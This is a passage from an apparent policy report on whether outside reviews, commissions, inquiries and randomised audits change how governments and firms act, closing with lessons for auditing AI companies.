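The Los Angeles police ran a programme called Operation LASER, which gave people points for things such as gang membership and violent offences and put the highest scorers on a list of "chronic offenders". People also got a point for each recent contact with the police, so one stop made another more likely. The department's Inspector General reviewed the programme in March 2019, along with PredPol, commercial software that predicted where crimes would occur. He reported that 44 per cent of the people on the list had at most one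 arrest for a violent crime, and that officers had applied the criteria inconsistently.

The police chief, Michel Moore, quickly ended what remained of LASER in April 2019, but the department had already suspended the list the previous August, after local campaigners packed a public hearing and demanded the review. The Inspector General could not establish whether PredPol worked, and the department kept it until April 2020, when Moore dropped it, citing pandemic budget cuts. The campaigners argued that the data-driven programme that replaced both systems preserved much of the old approach.

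Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. In April 2021 the city's Court of Audit, a standing body with a legal right to municipal records, warned that factors such as a person's command of Dutch could lead to biased results. The city stopped using the model later that year. The national cabinet had just fallen over a similar matter, so officials would have known the political danger without the audit. Stopping was also easy because the city had other ways to choose whom to investigate.

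The Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home really did. It used a simple profile based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. In June 2023 journalists reported that the students it accused of cheating overwhelmingly had a migration background, and the minister told DUO to stop using the profile while outsiders investigated. PwC and the non-profit Algorithm Audit reported in 2024. Algorithm Audit obtained figures on students' origins from the national statistics office, which let it measure a bias that DUO could not see in its own data.

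The halt at DUO came months before the audits, so they cannot have caused it, but they did confirm what had been an allegation. The minister apologised on the day he published PwC's report, and in November 2024 the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

### Which differences fit the outcomes

| System | Outside review | What stopped the harmful practice | Delay after the review | Cost of putting it right |
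| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Ombudsman, April 2017 | Lawsuits and the Solicitor-General's opinion | 31 months | A$746 million repaid, A$1.751 billion written off |
| Horizon | Second Sight, July 2013 | Private legal advice for prosecutions; a High Court ruling for the claim that the data were reliable | Months for prosecutions; 77 months for the ruling | More than £1 billion |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Ombudsman, August 2017 | A change of mind by the top court, under public pressure | 26 months | Billions of euros |
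| Operation LASER | Inspector General, March 2019 | The police chief's decision | 1 month; list already suspended | Little |
| Rotterdam welfare model | Court of Audit, April 2021 | The city's decision | Months | Little |
| DUO student grants | PwC and Algorithm Audit, 2024 | The minister's decision, after press reports | Halted before the audits | €61 million |

None of the reviewers in the table could order a stop, so their legal power cannot explain why some systems stopped sooner. The courts' legal power explains a good deal about how the slow cases ended, but it had limits. Dutch judges supported the tax authority for years, and the Australian government avoided a ruling until its own lawyers advised that it would lose.

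Publicity does not distinguish the two groups well either. Australian media covered Robodebt widely in January 2017, well before the Ombudsman reported, and the government responded by attacking its critics. Publicity seems to have worked faster where the operator had no plausible clean report to cite.

In each of the slow cases, the operator had a lawyer's opinion that it had done something wrong and withheld that opinion from the people it had harmed. Nobody has produced such an opinion from Los Angeles, Rotterdam or DUO. Early publication might have shortened the slow cases by years, but Glenn's experience suggests that access alone may not be enough. The reviewer must also be able to judge the opinion and be willing to publish that judgement.

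How much each agency stood to lose by stopping fits the outcomes best. Los Angeles and Rotterdam gave up tools they could easily replace, and neither had to repay thousands of people. Human Services would have lost its promised savings and exposed itself to refunds, and the Post Office would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions. DUO fits less well, because €61 million is a substantial sum for a student-grant programme. It may have moved quickly because Dutch ministers had recently seen what happened to colleagues who delayed, which would also help to explain Rotterdam. Six cases are too few to separate the effect of that lesson from the effect of potential losses.

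Most of Robodebt's victims received their letters after the Ombudsman's first investigation, so an admission in April 2017 would have required far smaller refunds than the one in 2019. The longer the government delayed, the more people it had to repay and the more statements it had to retract, which gave the officials responsible more reason to carry on.

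## What counts of many commissions and inquiries show

A few researchers have studied how often reviews change anything by counting what happened after large groups of commissions. They have many cases to study. Congress alone has created over 170 commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In Britain, 54 public inquiries made 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, according to a count by the Institute for Government, a think tank, cited in Solicitors Journal.

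Published success rates range from about 10 to about 80 per cent. Much of this spread comes from different definitions of success, so a rate means little without the definition used.

### Half of the commissions, a tenth of the advice

Thomas Wolanin made the first systematic count in 1975. He traced the government's response to 99 US presidential commissions and found that the executive branch or Congress acted on an important recommendation in roughly half of the cases. *Terrorism and National Security Reform* summarises the result (Tama, 2011).

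Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reached a much gloomier figure in *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007), for which she followed up 12 unclassified studies of American intelligence and counter-terrorism from the decade before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The studies made 340 recommendations for improving intelligence. By the time of the attacks, the government had fully implemented 35 (10 per cent), partly implemented 30, and implemented 7 to an unknown extent. The other 268 (79 per cent) had led to no action. Even the 35 were mostly suggestions to study the problem more, according to her blog post about the book, *9/11* (Zegart, 2007).

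These two findings are compatible, because Wolanin counted commissions and Zegart counted recommendations. Suppose every commission makes ten important recommendations, and the government has an independent 7 per cent chance of acting on each. The chance that it acts on at least one is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. About half of the commissions would then pass Wolanin's test, even though the government did not act on 93 per cent of their important recommendations.

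Zegart's 79 per cent is also better evidence about advice on intelligence in general than about commissions. Six of her 12 studies came from blue-ribbon commissions, but those six contained only 97 of the 340 recommendations. Another 80 came from think tanks, and 163 came from government sources, including the FBI's own strategic plan and a long study by congressional staff.

Zegart's results also depend on her end date. Stopping the count in September 2001 made sense because she wanted to know whether the agencies had adapted in time, but it gave some recommendations five years to succeed and others only a few months. The Hart-Rudman Commission, for example, which warned of a direct attack on American soil, published its final report in early 2001 and proposed a homeland security agency. The Bush administration largely ignored it. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman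 wrote a bill based on the proposal, and in November 2002 the government created the Department of Homeland Security, with about 180,000 employees.

*US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (Warner and McDonald, 2005) examined 14 major official studies. On Tama's reading, it found that four of them had led to important reforms.

### Tama's 51 commissions

Tama studied all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He included a commission only if it was temporary and purely advisory, had at least one private citizen as a member, and had to report within four years.

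He measured influence by checking whether the government adopted a commission's main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commissioners, staff and officials and asked them to rate a commission's impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The 9/11 Commission had the highest average rating, 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces had the lowest, 1.33. The median was 2.95, just below the midpoint.

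Tama then ran statistical tests with controls for other features of the commissions, as he describes in *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (Tama, 2011). Three conditions went with greater influence:

- The commission followed a disaster or scandal. A crisis makes the existing policy unpopular, so politicians want a proposal to rally around.
- The executive branch appointed it. Congress takes longer to choose members, and the panels it chooses tend to be more divided.
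- Its mandate was narrow, which makes it easier for members to agree and to campaign for what they recommend.

Tama also tested a rival theory that panels with more expertise have more influence. He thinks most commissions owe their influence to political credibility, which comes from respected members of both parties signing the same report. Over two-thirds of the commissions he studied were unanimous (*Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, Tama, 2011).

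*Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo by the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, gives averages from Tama's work. The executive's crisis commissions had about half of their recommendations adopted, while commissions formed without a crisis had about 31 per cent fully adopted. But Congress created the most influential commission, the 9/11 Commission, and gave it a broad mandate. It did follow a crisis, and it had a unanimous report and members who kept lobbying with private money after it officially disbanded.

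The interview scores are the weakest part of the study. In a set of reviews by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*, Loch Johnson points out that the scores rest on between 2 and 20 interviews per commission, with a median of 6. The Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08, although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next 18 months. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, and Johnson lists several quiet changes that it encouraged. He worked for Aspin-Brown, so he isn't neutral, but the Bremer score is odd regardless. Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have known about changes behind the scenes.

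Tama and Zegart disagree partly because they studied different years. Few of the commissions in Zegart's decade followed a crisis, and Tama would expect most of those to fail. They also used different tests. Zegart asked whether agencies had carried out a recommendation, while Tama asked only whether the government had adopted it. He argues that a commission has usually disbanded by the time agencies implement its ideas, so it can't be blamed for what they do. That is fair to commissions, but adoption is a poor measure of whether an operator changed. The 9/11 Commission wanted a strong director of national intelligence to run the spy agencies. Congress created the post without much of the intended power, and this counts as an adoption. The safety office NASA set up in 1986 would probably count too, although it never got the direct authority that the Rogers Commission wanted.

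### Pressure from the White House after the report

The Robb-Silberman Commission is Tama's best example of a panel that accomplished more than its creator seems to have intended. In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that he had found none. Within days President Bush appointed the commission, led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, mainly to relieve political pressure in an election year. The commission was to examine the intelligence agencies, but not how the White House had used their work.

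It reported in March 2005, making 74 proposals and complaining that the agencies had "an almost perfect record of resisting external recommendations". Bush ordered the agency heads to tell Frances Townsend, his homeland security adviser, how they planned to implement each proposal. Over the following months Townsend met the agency heads often and pressed them on the proposals they were resisting.

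One proposal was to merge three FBI divisions into a national security service and give the new director of national intelligence control of its budget. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, opposed it, but Bush endorsed it, and within a year the FBI had a national security branch. The Justice Department, whose officials disagreed among themselves, got a new national security division. A Justice Department official told Tama that the reforms "wouldn't have happened but for the commission", and a senior FBI official said much the same of the bureau's reorganisation. The FBI had fought the change, so its official had little reason to flatter the commission. These statements are better evidence that a commission caused reform than most of the case histories provide.

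The commission supplied the ideas and the political cover, and Townsend followed up with the president's authority. After the *Challenger* accident, by contrast, the Rogers Commission left NASA to report on its own progress.

The White House could be tough because the reforms burdened the agencies rather than the White House itself. *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* (Tama), a later article, describes commissions as useful tools for presidents who want more power over agencies. Bush might have pressed less hard for changes to his own office. An operator that commissions a review of itself has nobody in Townsend's position, unless its own head will overrule the managers who object.

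### The British record

British public inquiries cost far more than American commissions and take much longer. The American commissions Tama studied cost an average of $3 million. *Public inquiries*, a report for the Institute for Government (McKee, Pannell and Norris, 2025), puts the average cost of a British inquiry at £8.2 million between 2005 and 2014 and £69.4 million in the following decade. Governments still launched 63 inquiries in the 20 years from 2005, up from 41 in the previous 20, and a record 27 were under way in December 2025.

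Statutory inquiries that finished in the five years to early 2025 took nearly five years on average, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025). During the inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, Britain had five prime ministers, and seven ministers ran the department responsible. If Tama is right that the opportunity for reform passes soon after a crisis, many British inquiries report too late.

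It is hard to find out what happens to the recommendations of public inquiries. The Inquiries Act 2005 does not require anyone to respond to a recommendation or carry it out. In 2018 the National Audit Office's *Investigation into government funded inquiries* looked at 10 of the 26 inquiries that had started and finished since 2005. The government had accepted about 45 per cent of the recommendations, according to *NAO*, Rutter's 2018 article for Civil Service World. Eight of the 10 inquiries had made recommendations, and the auditors found readily accessible information on progress for only four of those eight.

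One count of adopted recommendations is lower still. The Thirlwall Inquiry, which is examining how a hospital in Chester handled the deaths of babies in its care, reviewed 29 earlier inquiries. McKee and colleagues report that the authorities had adopted 302 of more than 1,400 recommendations, or about 22 per cent at most. The inquiry had published a list of past health recommendations with the health department's comments, and some participants argued that the real record was considerably better than the list suggested.

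A House of Lords committee that examined inquiries in 2024 called any failure to carry out accepted recommendations "inexcusable", according to UK Parliament's *Failing to follow up on public inquiry recommendations risks avoidable mistakes*. An earlier Lords committee had recommended improvements to inquiries in 2014, and the new committee had to put 25 of those recommendations to the government again. The UK Government replied that it had already implemented at least two of the 25, both about sharing experience between inquiries. A committee of Parliament and the Cabinet Office can therefore disagree even about whether officials are keeping a list of contacts, so outsiders have little hope of settling harder questions, such as whether a hospital has changed its culture.

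Parliament seldom follows up on public inquiries. Kirkaldy (2017), in *Aftermath of public inquiries "being neglected", warns Institute for Government*, reported that select committees had fully followed up only six of 68 inquiries since 1990. The Lords committee wanted a new parliamentary committee to do the follow-up.

### Bodies that keep their own score

Standing bodies report much higher implementation rates. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, calculates its rate after four years. In the early 2020s it reported that agencies had implemented about 70 to 80 per cent of its recommendations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and can't order anyone to act on its findings, but it puts its long-run success rate at around four in five.

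Both bodies keep a public list of their recommendations, ask for evidence of progress, and decide for themselves when to close each one. The US Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days. This persistent follow-up probably raises the rate.

A high average can include reforms that took decades. After two trains collided in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB called for automatic controls that would stop a train if its driver missed a signal. Congress required them on main lines in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

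The World Bank's Inspection Panel has no comparable rate, because it investigates whether the Bank broke its own policies and leaves the remedy to the Bank's managers, who write an action plan and report on it to the directors. The directors have been able to ask the Panel to verify that the managers did what they promised only since 2020, so a count of completed action plans would mostly measure how the managers rated their own work.

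One temporary commission has scored nearly as well as the standing bodies. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to devise a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks. It met none of Tama's three conditions, yet within two years the government had implemented 58 per cent of its 82 initial recommendations at least in part, according to FDD. Its members included four sitting legislators and four executive branch officials, and its staff turned 54 of the recommendations into draft laws. After the commission closed, a successor project at FDD continued to publish annual progress reports, so the people grading the government's progress were closely connected to those who had written the advice.

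### Why the rates don't compare

| Source of the advice | What counted as success | Rate | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 presidential commissions (Wolanin) | Government acted on an important recommendation | About half of commissions | Researcher |
| National security commissions (FDD, from Tama) | Government adopted the recommendation | About half after a crisis, 31% without one | Researcher |
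| 12 intelligence studies (Zegart) | Full implementation by September 2001 | 10% | Researcher |
| British inquiries, 2018 sample (Rutter) | Government accepted the recommendation | About 45% | Auditors, from official replies |
| 29 earlier British inquiries (McKee and colleagues) | Authorities adopted the recommendation | About 22% | A later inquiry |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission (FDD) | At least partial implementation within two years | 58% | Its successor project |
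| GAO | Implementation within four years | About 70–80% | GAO |
| NTSB | Action that the NTSB finds acceptable | About 80% | NTSB |

The table counts each recommendation once, however large the change it calls for. GAO often asks an agency to update its guidance or collect better data, while several of the intelligence studies proposed reorganising the whole system of spy agencies. The table therefore doesn't show that GAO is seven or eight times as effective as the intelligence studies.

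Reviewers can also raise their adoption rate by asking for less. A director of the Solarium Commission said that "every recommendation was created with political compromise in mind". This may well be sensible, since advice is no help unless someone follows it. But a commission could also raise its rate by dropping its most important recommendation, if that was the hardest to accept. By contrast, the Kerner Commission of 1967–68 told President Johnson that white institutions had created and maintained the black ghetto. Its report sold over two million copies, but Tama says it led to no significant changes in policy.

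Time also explains some of the differences. The government had implemented 22 per cent of the Solarium Commission's recommendations after one year and about three-quarters after five. Counts of inquiries also vary. Shepheard, in *Parliament must help public inquiries deliver change*, counts 68 British inquiries since 1990, while the Institute for Government later counted 54 between 1990 and 2024, so the two must define an inquiry differently.

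The rates are more useful for comparing agencies judged by the same auditor. If one agency implements 90 per cent of GAO's advice and another only 40 per cent, the difference is worth investigating.

### Which events get an inquiry

All of these studies start with reviews that somebody chose to appoint. Raviv Sulitzeanu-Kenan, a political scientist, used British data to examine how ministers decide whether to hold an inquiry after a crisis. He found that short-term blame avoidance, media attention and the government's popularity all strongly influenced the decision. Ministers therefore don't pick a representative sample of public failures, and they are often already under pressure to act on the ones they pick.

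An invented example shows how far this could distort a count. Suppose 1,000 programmes do harm, and half of them are in the news. The government reforms 50 per cent of the programmes in the news and 10 per cent of the others, whether or not there is an inquiry. Ministers appoint inquiries into 400 of the programmes in the news and 50 of the others.

| | Programmes | Reformed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
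| With an inquiry | 450 | 205 | 46% |
| Without an inquiry | 550 | 95 | 17% |

A researcher who compared the two groups would conclude that inquiries nearly triple the chance of reform, although in this example they have no effect. A simple comparison can also make inquiries look less useful than they are, if ministers appoint them mainly to delay reforms that would otherwise happen at once.

The same problem affects Tama's strongest result. He found that commissions formed after a crisis have more influence than those formed in quiet times, but reforms are more common after a crisis anyway. Comparing crises that led to a commission with similar crises that did not would help isolate the commission's contribution, but all 51 of his cases have a commission. His interviews about Robb-Silberman address the problem directly, because officials told him what they thought would have happened without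 the commission. Few of the other counts in the table include similar evidence.

### Halts hardly appear

The studies in the table record whether the government adopted or carried out a recommendation. They count proposals to end a programme together with proposals to train its staff, so none of the rates shows how often programmes were halted. Most of the recommendations call for improvements. In Zegart's catalogue, 84 per cent concerned personnel and information sharing, coordination between agencies, priorities, or human spies.

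The reports in her catalogue did recommend ending or revising one policy, a safeguard the CIA adopted in 1995. It required officers to get approval from headquarters before recruiting informants suspected of human rights violations. Many of the studies recommended revising the rule, and the Bremer Commission recommended rescinding it. The rule stayed in place until after the attacks of 2001.

Of the commissions Tama studied, the two that came closest to halting something both concerned military deployments. In October 1983 a bomb killed 241 American servicemen in Beirut. A commission under Robert Long, a retired admiral, sharply criticised US policy in Lebanon, and Tama concludes that this hastened President Reagan's decision to withdraw. The report strengthened the position of the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, who already opposed the deployment and had sponsored the commission.

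The second is the Iraq Study Group, which in 2006 recommended a gradual withdrawal from Iraq. President Bush rejected its main proposals and sent more troops. Tama still credits the group with influence, because Barack Obama based his campaign plan on its report and then carried it out as president. But in the reviews by Holsti and colleagues, Glenn Hastedt thinks Tama overreaches here, and Ole Holsti notes that Bush's own administration had agreed in 2008 to remove all US forces by the end of 2011.

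Neither the case histories nor these counts show how often operators stop something when a review advises them to. Measuring that would require a list of such reviews with a record of whether each operator stopped, and none of these researchers compiled one.

Tama excluded the American base-closure commissions because they had more than advisory power. In five rounds between 1988 and 2005, they chose military bases to close, and the Pentagon closed hundreds of installations. The president and Congress had to accept or reject each list as a whole, so no legislator could remove a local base from it. From 1990, a list that the president approved took effect unless Congress voted it down. People who wanted to keep a base open therefore had to win a vote, as did those who wanted to keep the NSA's phone-records programme running past its expiry date.

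## Field experiments on auditors and inspections

Assigning auditors by lottery avoids the selection problem that distorts counts of commissions. If chance decides which factories or villages get an auditor, the audited group should resemble the others in every other way. Any later difference in behaviour too large to be luck is then an effect of the audit. Researchers have used lotteries to study audits of factories in India, village roads in Indonesia and town halls in Brazil.

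### Who pays the pollution auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the scheme's second tier chose and paid a private auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the smoke and waste water, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (US$480) on average for an audit, while the work cost roughly 40,000 at a textile factory, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the scheme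 abolished because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but they lost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For two years, 233 plants chosen by lottery followed new rules:

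- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

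Towards the end, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that dust in boiler smoke was within the legal limit at 93 per cent of these plants, though only just at most of them, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules passed about 85 per cent of readings, and the colleges passed about 56 per cent. If all the errors favoured the plants, about a third of the auditors' passes were false. Under the new rules, the auditors passed about 67 per cent and the colleges about 62 per cent, so on the same assumption roughly 8 per cent of the auditors' passes were false. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they passed readings 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain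 the improvement.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audit visits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Most of the improvement was in waste water. But the share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

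Average pollution fell without much change in compliance because the dirtiest plants, which started far above the limit, made the largest cuts. On one common measure of water pollution, plants that discharged without further treatment averaged about six times the limit. The dirtiest plants probably responded most because an honest audit was more likely to lead to penalties for them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in under 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, and in over 70 per cent when it was more than ten times the limit.

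The data are compatible with anything from almost no fall in pollution to about twice the estimated fall. Part of the estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts it to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations.

The researchers also could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at those plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the bonus was not randomly assigned. The researchers think the changes depend on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee without doing the work if nobody checked, and a plant free to choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one. The experiment is therefore weaker support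 than it may seem for proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund, which was only one of the four changes.

The package cost about US$1,300 per plant and had an estimated benefit of US$7,300, though the researchers call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### More inspections of the same factories

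*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment that the team ran at the same time. They doubled the rate at which the regulator inspected a group of plants and required it to assign the extra visits at random, but compliance rose only slightly.

The researchers' explanation is that the regulator had already been choosing its targets fairly well. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants it expected to pollute most might get ten. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits, and the regulator seldom imposed its harshest penalties on other plants. In the researchers' simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure depends on their model of how the regulator and the plants behave, because the experiment did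 not compare the two kinds of visit directly.

Duflo and colleagues still found that the regulator had poor information about pollution, and concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Baris, Gupta and Araral (2025) similarly argue in *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* that when regulators lack capacity and firms can game the tests, better inspections are a stronger deterrent than extra inspections or larger fines.

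Random inspections seem to have worked better in California. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared workplaces in dangerous industries that the state's safety agency had randomly picked for inspection with similar workplaces that it had not picked. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers detected no loss of jobs. Because they measured the harm itself, their result is more useful than a count of violations. One possible reason for the contrast with Gujarat, which neither study tested, is that safety hazards are easier to fix. An employer can often install a missing machine guard in a day, while a textile factory may need expensive equipment to clean its waste water.

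### Audits of village roads in Java

In 2003 and 2004, 608 villages on the Indonesian island of Java were each about to surface a dirt road under a national programme. A typical village had about US$8,800 to spend on its road. Local teams bought the materials and hired the workers, so they could steal by inflating receipts or by charging for work that villagers had done without pay.

The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 per cent of such projects. For *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) arranged for the agency to check every project in 283 of the villages. He randomly selected whole subdistricts rather than individual villages, because officials who heard about an audit in the next village might have expected one too. The villages learned of the audit after the programme had fixed their budgets but before they bought any materials.

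To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material had gone into them, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with the accounts. He also built test roads to learn how much material is normally lost during honest construction.

Making an audit certain reduced missing spending from 27.7 to 19.2 per cent, or by almost a third, according to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised trials. The result is more impressive because many people thought the audit agency itself was corrupt.

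But nearly a fifth of the money still went missing in villages where everyone knew the auditors were coming. Olken argues that this happened because the auditors mostly found procedural faults and rarely found evidence that could prove a crime. Village officials were rarely prosecuted. They were more likely to be embarrassed, because the auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting and officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the road jobs to their own relatives, so they may have replaced some of the theft with favours that were harder to call a violation.

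Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the spending. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the total amount of missing money did not measurably fall. Anonymous comment forms helped only when schools distributed them, because village leaders otherwise passed the forms to their own supporters.

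Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined Olken's experiment and found that villagers' participation did substantially reduce missing spending in villages without an audit, but that the effect disappeared in villages with one. They argue that people may put less effort into monitoring when they expect the government to do it. This gives some support to Michael Power's complaint that formal audits displace local accountability, although the finding relies on smaller groups of villages than Olken's main comparison.

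### Repeat audits of Brazilian municipalities

Brazil's federal government began auditing municipalities chosen by public lottery in 2003. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one or two weeks in each municipality, examining accounts and visiting building projects, and the government published their reports online. By February 2015 it had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities.

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities that a lottery had selected for their first audit with municipalities that it had also selected before. Corruption was about 8 per cent lower in those with an earlier audit. Both groups had the same chance of selection, so this figure measures the effect of having been through an audit. The lottery itself may have reduced corruption everywhere, but this comparison can't detect that.

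The average municipality received 15 million reais a year in federal money, and auditors found that about 30 per cent of the funds they examined had been diverted. That implies a loss of 4.5 million reais a year. The researchers estimate that the audits saved about 567,000 reais of this, or an eighth, including their effect on neighbouring municipalities.

Audits of neighbouring municipalities help to explain why audits worked. Mayors cannot know how likely future audits are, but they can learn from what happens nearby. According to the researchers' account for the Inter-American Development Bank, corruption fell by 7.5 per cent in municipalities that had AM radio and an audited neighbour, and by 10.4 per cent in those with local television.

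An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 per cent more likely. Avis and colleagues then built a model of mayors' choices to separate the fear of legal punishment from the effects of elections. In the model, that fear accounts for 72 per cent of the fall in corruption. The 20 per cent figure comes from comparing municipalities that the lottery had picked with those it had not, but the 72 per cent also depends on the model's assumptions about what mayors know and want.

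The audits did not reduce mismanagement, which the researchers define as irregularities that were not corrupt. The audits may also have had little effect on officials below the mayor. In *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, Ferrali and Kim studied bureaucrats under the same programme. In the short run, they found improvement only in managerial practices, and only in highly corrupt municipalities. This surprised them because Brazilian law provides for severe punishment of corrupt bureaucrats.

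Avis and colleagues summarise two related studies in which the timing of the audit threat varied. In May 2009 the Brazilian government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, which raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. Zamboni and Litschig found that the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 per cent. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports released just before an election reduced corruption for a while, but the improvement had faded by later rounds of audits.

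### Public opinion and the appointment of a commission

An operator might also act because an outside review changes public opinion. Miller and Reeves (2017), in *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions*, ran four survey experiments comparing reactions to a president who acts directly and one who hands the issue to a commission. They found no significant difference in public approval or in how effective people expected the resulting policy to be.

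This counts against the idea that appointing a commission makes a policy more credible with voters. It also gives the sceptics some support, because a president who appoints a commission seems to get as much approval as one who acts. But the lack of a significant difference does not prove that there was none. The experiments also tested reactions to a president's decision to appoint a commission, whereas Jordan Tama's theory is mainly about how a unanimous report affects politicians after a crisis.

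### Pay, certainty and punishment

| Experiment | What the lottery changed | Punishment that operators faced | Change in conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gujarat auditors | Auditor, payer, fee and back-checks together | Closure or loss of power, mostly for extreme violations | Less pollution, mainly at the dirtiest plants |
| Gujarat inspections | Twice as many visits | The same | Slightly more compliance |
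| Javanese roads | Chance of an audit, from 4% to 100% | Public embarrassment and repayment; prosecution rare | Missing spending down by almost a third |
| Brazil, repeat audits | Whether there had been an earlier audit | Legal action and loss of office | Corruption down 8% |

The evidence on auditor pay is strong but narrow, because it comes from one experiment in one industry. Auditors who depended on their clients for work reported false passes. The same audit firms reported far fewer when someone else assigned them, paid them and checked their readings. Licensing, compulsory rotation and the threat of losing the licence had not prevented the false reports, although many auditing proposals rely on these measures.

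The case for making audits more certain is good, but the benefit of each extra audit probably varies. In Brazil, raising the risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points cut irregular purchasing by about a fifth. In Java, raising it by 96 points cut missing spending by less than a third. An increase may matter most when the risk starts near zero, but the comparison is only suggestive because the two studies measured different things and Brazilian mayors may have feared the courts more than officials in Java did.

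None of these experiments randomized the punishment, so their evidence about its effect is indirect. Most of that evidence fits the payoff model, since the factories that cleaned up were the ones most likely to lose their electricity. The case of the Brazilian bureaucrats suggests that a severe legal penalty may not be enough.

### From factories to AI companies

Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms, but executives of only six companies signed the White House document. Suppose a lottery gave three of those companies a new kind of auditor. Even if all three then behaved better than any of the other three, the chance of that happening by luck would be one in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. A weaker result would be almost no evidence that the new auditors had an effect.

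Experiments are more practical on individual evaluations. As in Gujarat, a random fifth could be repeated, which for the Belfer Center's 449 reports would have required about 90 extra evaluations. Researchers could also run larger trials among the many employers or hospitals that use similar AI tools, though the results might not apply to the developers of frontier models.

The disagreement over what to measure is harder to overcome. In Gujarat the auditor and the college sampled the same outlet with the same method, and the law set a numerical limit. A second laboratory could put the same harmful requests to the same AI model and catch an evaluator who had invented the results, but this would not settle whether those were the right requests. Raji and colleagues write that before 2019 the US government's regular test of facial recognition software did not measure differences between demographic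 groups. The test therefore did not show that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Repeating it at a second laboratory would not have shown this either, and a bonus for matching results would have rewarded both laboratories.

The median back-check in Gujarat took place ten days after the audit, and an AI company could update its model in that time. But the company can save an exact copy of the model for another evaluator to test, whereas nobody can measure a factory's past emissions again. The copy still does not reproduce everything about how people use the system. Factory audits could also have differed from ordinary operation, because factories knew the audit dates and could have run their pollution-control equipment only on those days.

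Randomly assigning auditors for a single year may also work poorly for AI. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. They note that auditors in a market with few firms have more reputation to protect, which might help with AI evaluators. But in their view, American experience suggests that reputation is not enough without regulatory oversight.

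The biggest difference may be punishment. In the year before the experiment, the Gujarat regulator cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits. For frontier AI, the Belfer Center's researchers documented only one case of binding action. Even in Gujarat, honest audits did little to change plants that expected mild penalties. Better pay and random back-checks might therefore make AI evaluations more accurate without changing what the companies do.

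## Audits of companies' algorithms

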